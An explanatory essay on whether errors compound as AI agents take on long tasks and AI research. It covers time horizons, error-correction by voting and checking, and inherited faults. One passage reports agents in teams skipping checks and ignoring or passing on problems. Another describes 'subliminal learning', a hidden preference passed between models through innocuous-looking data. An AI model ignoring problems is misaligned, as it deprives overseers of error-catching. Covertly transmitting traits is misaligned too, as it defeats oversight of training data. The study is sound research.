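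Verified software can still have bugs, though, because a proof shows only that the code meets its specification. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. All of them came from mistakes in the specifications and verification tools, or from wrong assumptions about the unverified software around the verified code, rather than from the parts that the proofs covered correctly.

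The 737 MAX crashes involved a flaw in the specification of MCAS, a flight-control program. MCAS pushed the nose down when its sensor reported a steep angle of attack, as Boeing had designed it to do. Even a flawless proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the crashes. To prevent them, engineers needed to specify what MCAS should do when the sensor was wrong.

A machine that redesigns itself could prove that a faster compiler translates programs correctly or that a new chip multiplies correctly, because people know how to specify those tasks. But nobody can yet write a specification for good judgement or for choosing promising research ideas. The machine would have to try a new version on real problems to learn whether it was better at these, and a few hundred successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent.

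## Whether errors compound when AI systems do long tasks and AI research

AI research is a long series of steps in which a researcher chooses an idea, writes code, runs an experiment, interprets the result and uses it to choose the next idea. Errors compound across these steps, as they do in Kremer's O-ring model. An AI system that gets each step right 99 times in 100 completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If small errors always ruined long work, Good's loop could hardly start.

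This arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If a test after each step reveals every mistake, and the system then repeats the failed step, it finishes all 100 steps every time, after about 101 attempts. If the test reveals only nine mistakes in ten, the chance of a faultless result is still about 90 per cent. Only undetected mistakes compound, because a detected one just adds a little work. The number of undetected mistakes therefore matters more than the total number an AI system makes.

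### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to real AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He used data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 per cent.

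Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then declines like radioactivity. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Likewise, an agent that can do a day's work half the time can do two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

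The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as *h* × ln *p*/ln 0.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had a 50 per cent horizon of up to 27 hours, more than three days' work, by November 2026. Under Ord's formula, their horizon would be about 8.7 hours at 80 per cent and only 23 minutes at 99 per cent, so they would be dependable only on very short jobs.

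### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR has also measured 80 per cent horizons, which allows a check. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo relayed those for two OpenAI models in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Measured 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon by Ord's formula | Measured 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
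| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

All three models did worse on shorter tasks than the formula predicts. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had the same ratio as GPT-5, its 80 per cent horizon would be about five hours.

People's results depart from the formula even more. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50 per cent on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20 per cent on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, it would have been 0.4 per cent on the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 per cent, because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of for each additional hour and a half.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

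Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to the data. On this curve, the chance of success is 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies both versions to a 27-hour horizon.

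| Failure rate | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1 per cent |
| Falling (*k* = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6 per cent |

If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, AI systems should succeed more often on very long tasks, and less often on short ones, than a constant rate would predict. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate curve, and the two can differ twentyfold in their estimates of how long a task can be for a system to complete it 99 per cent of the time. Ord therefore calls these 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain".

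The fitted curve does not show that agents become more reliable as they work, either. An agent might never fail at half of its tasks, while its chance of success at the other half halves every hour. Its overall success rate would be 75 per cent at one hour, 62.5 per cent at two and 56 per cent at three. The apparent failure rate would drop from 25 per cent in the first hour to 17 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third because the easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes, even though the failure rate within each task never changes.

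Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Even a failure rate that rises during every task can produce the curves METR observes. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, so Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate. For some of the leading models, the runs suggested a rising rate, but only assuming that the early part of a long task is as easy as the same work in a short task. Zhao tested that assumption separately and found it can fail.

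### METR's measurements in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the 2025 data that Ord used. At the faster rate, time horizons would grow tenfold in a year, and in Ord's model the failure rate for each hour of human work would fall to a tenth. Agents could then attempt tasks ten times as long without failing more often, which contradicts the fourth premise of the glitch argument.

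If this pace continued and the failure rate were constant, the 99 per cent horizon would reach today's 27 hours in about 22 months. With *k* at 0.6, it would take about three years.

The horizon itself is much less certain than the trend. METR's earlier set of tasks had too few long ones. Even after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

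The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain, since some come from a few attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 hours or 62 hours.

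The doublings are also not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes early progress look faster than it was but does not affect the recent doublings, which came at longer lengths.

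### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal figures cover work closer to what Good's loop requires. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March.

The agents' success rates on different kinds of task varied widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. If the failures were independent, a project that needed one task of each kind would succeed about a fifth of the time.

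If a typical task took three hours, Ord's formula would give these agents a half-life of about 1.4 hours in March and 2.7 hours in October. The October figure is a tenth of METR's 27 hours, and the doubling time would be seven or eight months instead of 3.6. The comparison is rough because staff may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, and because some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone.

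Ramez Naam thinks the gap discredits forecasts based on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, for the same models, METR-style 80 per cent horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI. The factor of 33 is not a direct measurement, because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from a separate index of AI capability. But the direction is hard to dispute, because real work is messier than a test with an automatic score and agents fail at it more often.

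Even so, a success rate of 46 per cent can be useful. An agent would complete ten such tasks in a row in only about one of 2,400 runs, but if researchers check each result and have the agent retry the failures, ten tasks take about 22 attempts on average. In practice, the agent would fail some tasks every time and a person would have to do them, and checking results also takes time.

### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

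Benchmarks of whole tasks do not show how a failure develops. To study this, Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a simple, repetitive exercise. Each model had a dictionary that matched words to numbers. In each turn it received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The exercise required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first turn right almost every time.

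Their accuracy still fell with each further turn. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Models made more new errors when the record contained more wrong answers. This is worse than the simple arithmetic, which assumes that each step has the same chance of going wrong regardless of earlier errors. Larger models showed the same effect.

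Models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues also point out that small improvements in accuracy matter a great deal in long tasks. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it raises the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

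Reasoning models can still make more mistakes on the same steps when the task is longer. Zhao gave the reasoning model Qwen3-8B chains of small sums, each of which used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps began a chain of 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which added only 144 tokens (pieces of text). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on longer chains. Both are far smaller than the leading models, so the effect may differ in size for those models.

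Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24. Its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. Splitting long work into short pieces therefore helps, provided that each piece starts from a verified result.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson, Giuseppe Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The model they used, GPT-4.1 mini, made a mistake in about 0.2 per cent of moves, so a single run would have contained about 2,000 errors.

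The researchers treated each move as a separate task. Each call to the model contained the current position and the rule for choosing a move, but not the long history of the puzzle. The system discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. For each move, it kept asking the model until one answer led every other by three votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

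The mathematics is a variation on von Neumann's majority vote. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and the system waits until one answer leads by *d* votes, it picks the wrong answer with a probability of at most

1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*d*)

With an error rate of 0.2 per cent and a lead of three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 120 million, and the chance of getting every move right is about 99 per cent. With a lead of two votes, the chance of getting every move right would be under 2 per cent. A puzzle 1,000 times as long would need a lead of only four votes to keep the risk of any error below 2 per cent, so the number of votes per move would rise by about a third.

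However, the puzzle is unusually easy to divide, because a known rule gives the correct move in every position and one short line of text describes everything the next call needs. Research has no such rule, but it does not need perfect results at every step if someone can check each piece of work and repeat the bad ones.

An agent with a half-life of 27 hours, working alone from start to finish on a project that would take a person 500 hours, would succeed less than once in 300,000 attempts. If the project is divided into 100 five-hour pieces and a perfect test checks each one, the agent needs about 114 attempts in all and wastes only an eighth of its effort. But if the test lets through one failure in 20, about half of all finished projects contain a hidden fault.

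### Shared mistakes and inattentive teams

Like von Neumann's vote, this method fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a quirk of the model makes it choose the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time in certain positions. A single answer would then be right 40 per cent of the time, but a vote that required a lead of three would be right only 23 per cent of the time. If one position in 100,000 were like this, a puzzle of a million moves would contain about ten such positions. The chance of getting through all of them would be less than one in a million, and more votes would reduce it further.

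Having different models vote on an answer catches fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so chance would give 33 per cent. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, voting may therefore catch a smaller share of those that remain.

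Agents can also check one another's work, but a team may check less than one agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have also found in human groups. Agents in teams made fewer checks and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

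Suppose one careful agent catches half of all faults. Four equally careful agents that check independently would miss 6 per cent. But if each relies on the other three and catches only a tenth, together they would miss 66 per cent, more than the single agent misses.

Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably solve the problem in these experiments. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, and both take little effort. The study measured safety rather than the speed of research, but an agent that ignores a problem can also ruin an experiment.

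### Work without an automatic score

AI systems have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to measure.

METR's November update therefore included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse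 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations matters more to Good's loop than most other skills. Bach asked how a machine that redesigns itself would know whether a change had made it better. A machine that cannot design a useful test of AI has to depend on people for the answer. The reported progress within a year suggests that this dependence may not last.

Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

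Still, a good deal of AI research can be checked. Researchers can measure whether a new training method produces a better score for the same amount of computing, and Mythos 5.2 did especially well on a task that involved training a small language model quickly. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might already be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, present error rates are low enough for AI to speed up research while people still make many of the judgements. The evidence does not yet show how much faster research could go without those people, because nobody would be there to catch errors of judgement that the AI missed.

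### Faults that pass to the next generation

AI systems increasingly help to build their successors by writing training code, producing training data and grading results. A fault could pass to a successor by any of these routes, and experiments have demonstrated transmission through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, which never mentioned owls. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

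Removing suspicious data would not have stopped the preference from passing between the models, because a reader would have seen nothing wrong with the numbers. But it passed only when both models had started from the same, or nearly the same, original model. A company may therefore avoid the problem by training each generation from scratch instead of repeatedly improving the same model.

Training models on other models' output can also degrade them gradually. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before. The models first lost information about rare cases and eventually produced nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data made the decline much milder. Developers also filter their models' output and test it against real results, which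 the experiment did not do.

Whether inherited faults pile up depends on testing. Suppose each generation adds 100 new faults, and testing removes half of all the faults present, old and new. The number left after testing settles at 100. If testing removes only a tenth, it settles at 900. Faults that the tests never detect keep accumulating, by 100 per generation if all the new faults are of this kind.

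A fault that weakens the testing itself is even more dangerous because it lets other faults through, much as a cell that loses mismatch repair accumulates other mutations. If an AI system grades its successor and both are biased toward the same kind of wrong answer, the successor will get a high grade and the fault will survive. An experiment with a measurable result can reveal such a fault even when both systems miss it. But the results of choosing a research direction may take months or years to arrive, and by then several more generations of AI systems may have inherited the mistake.
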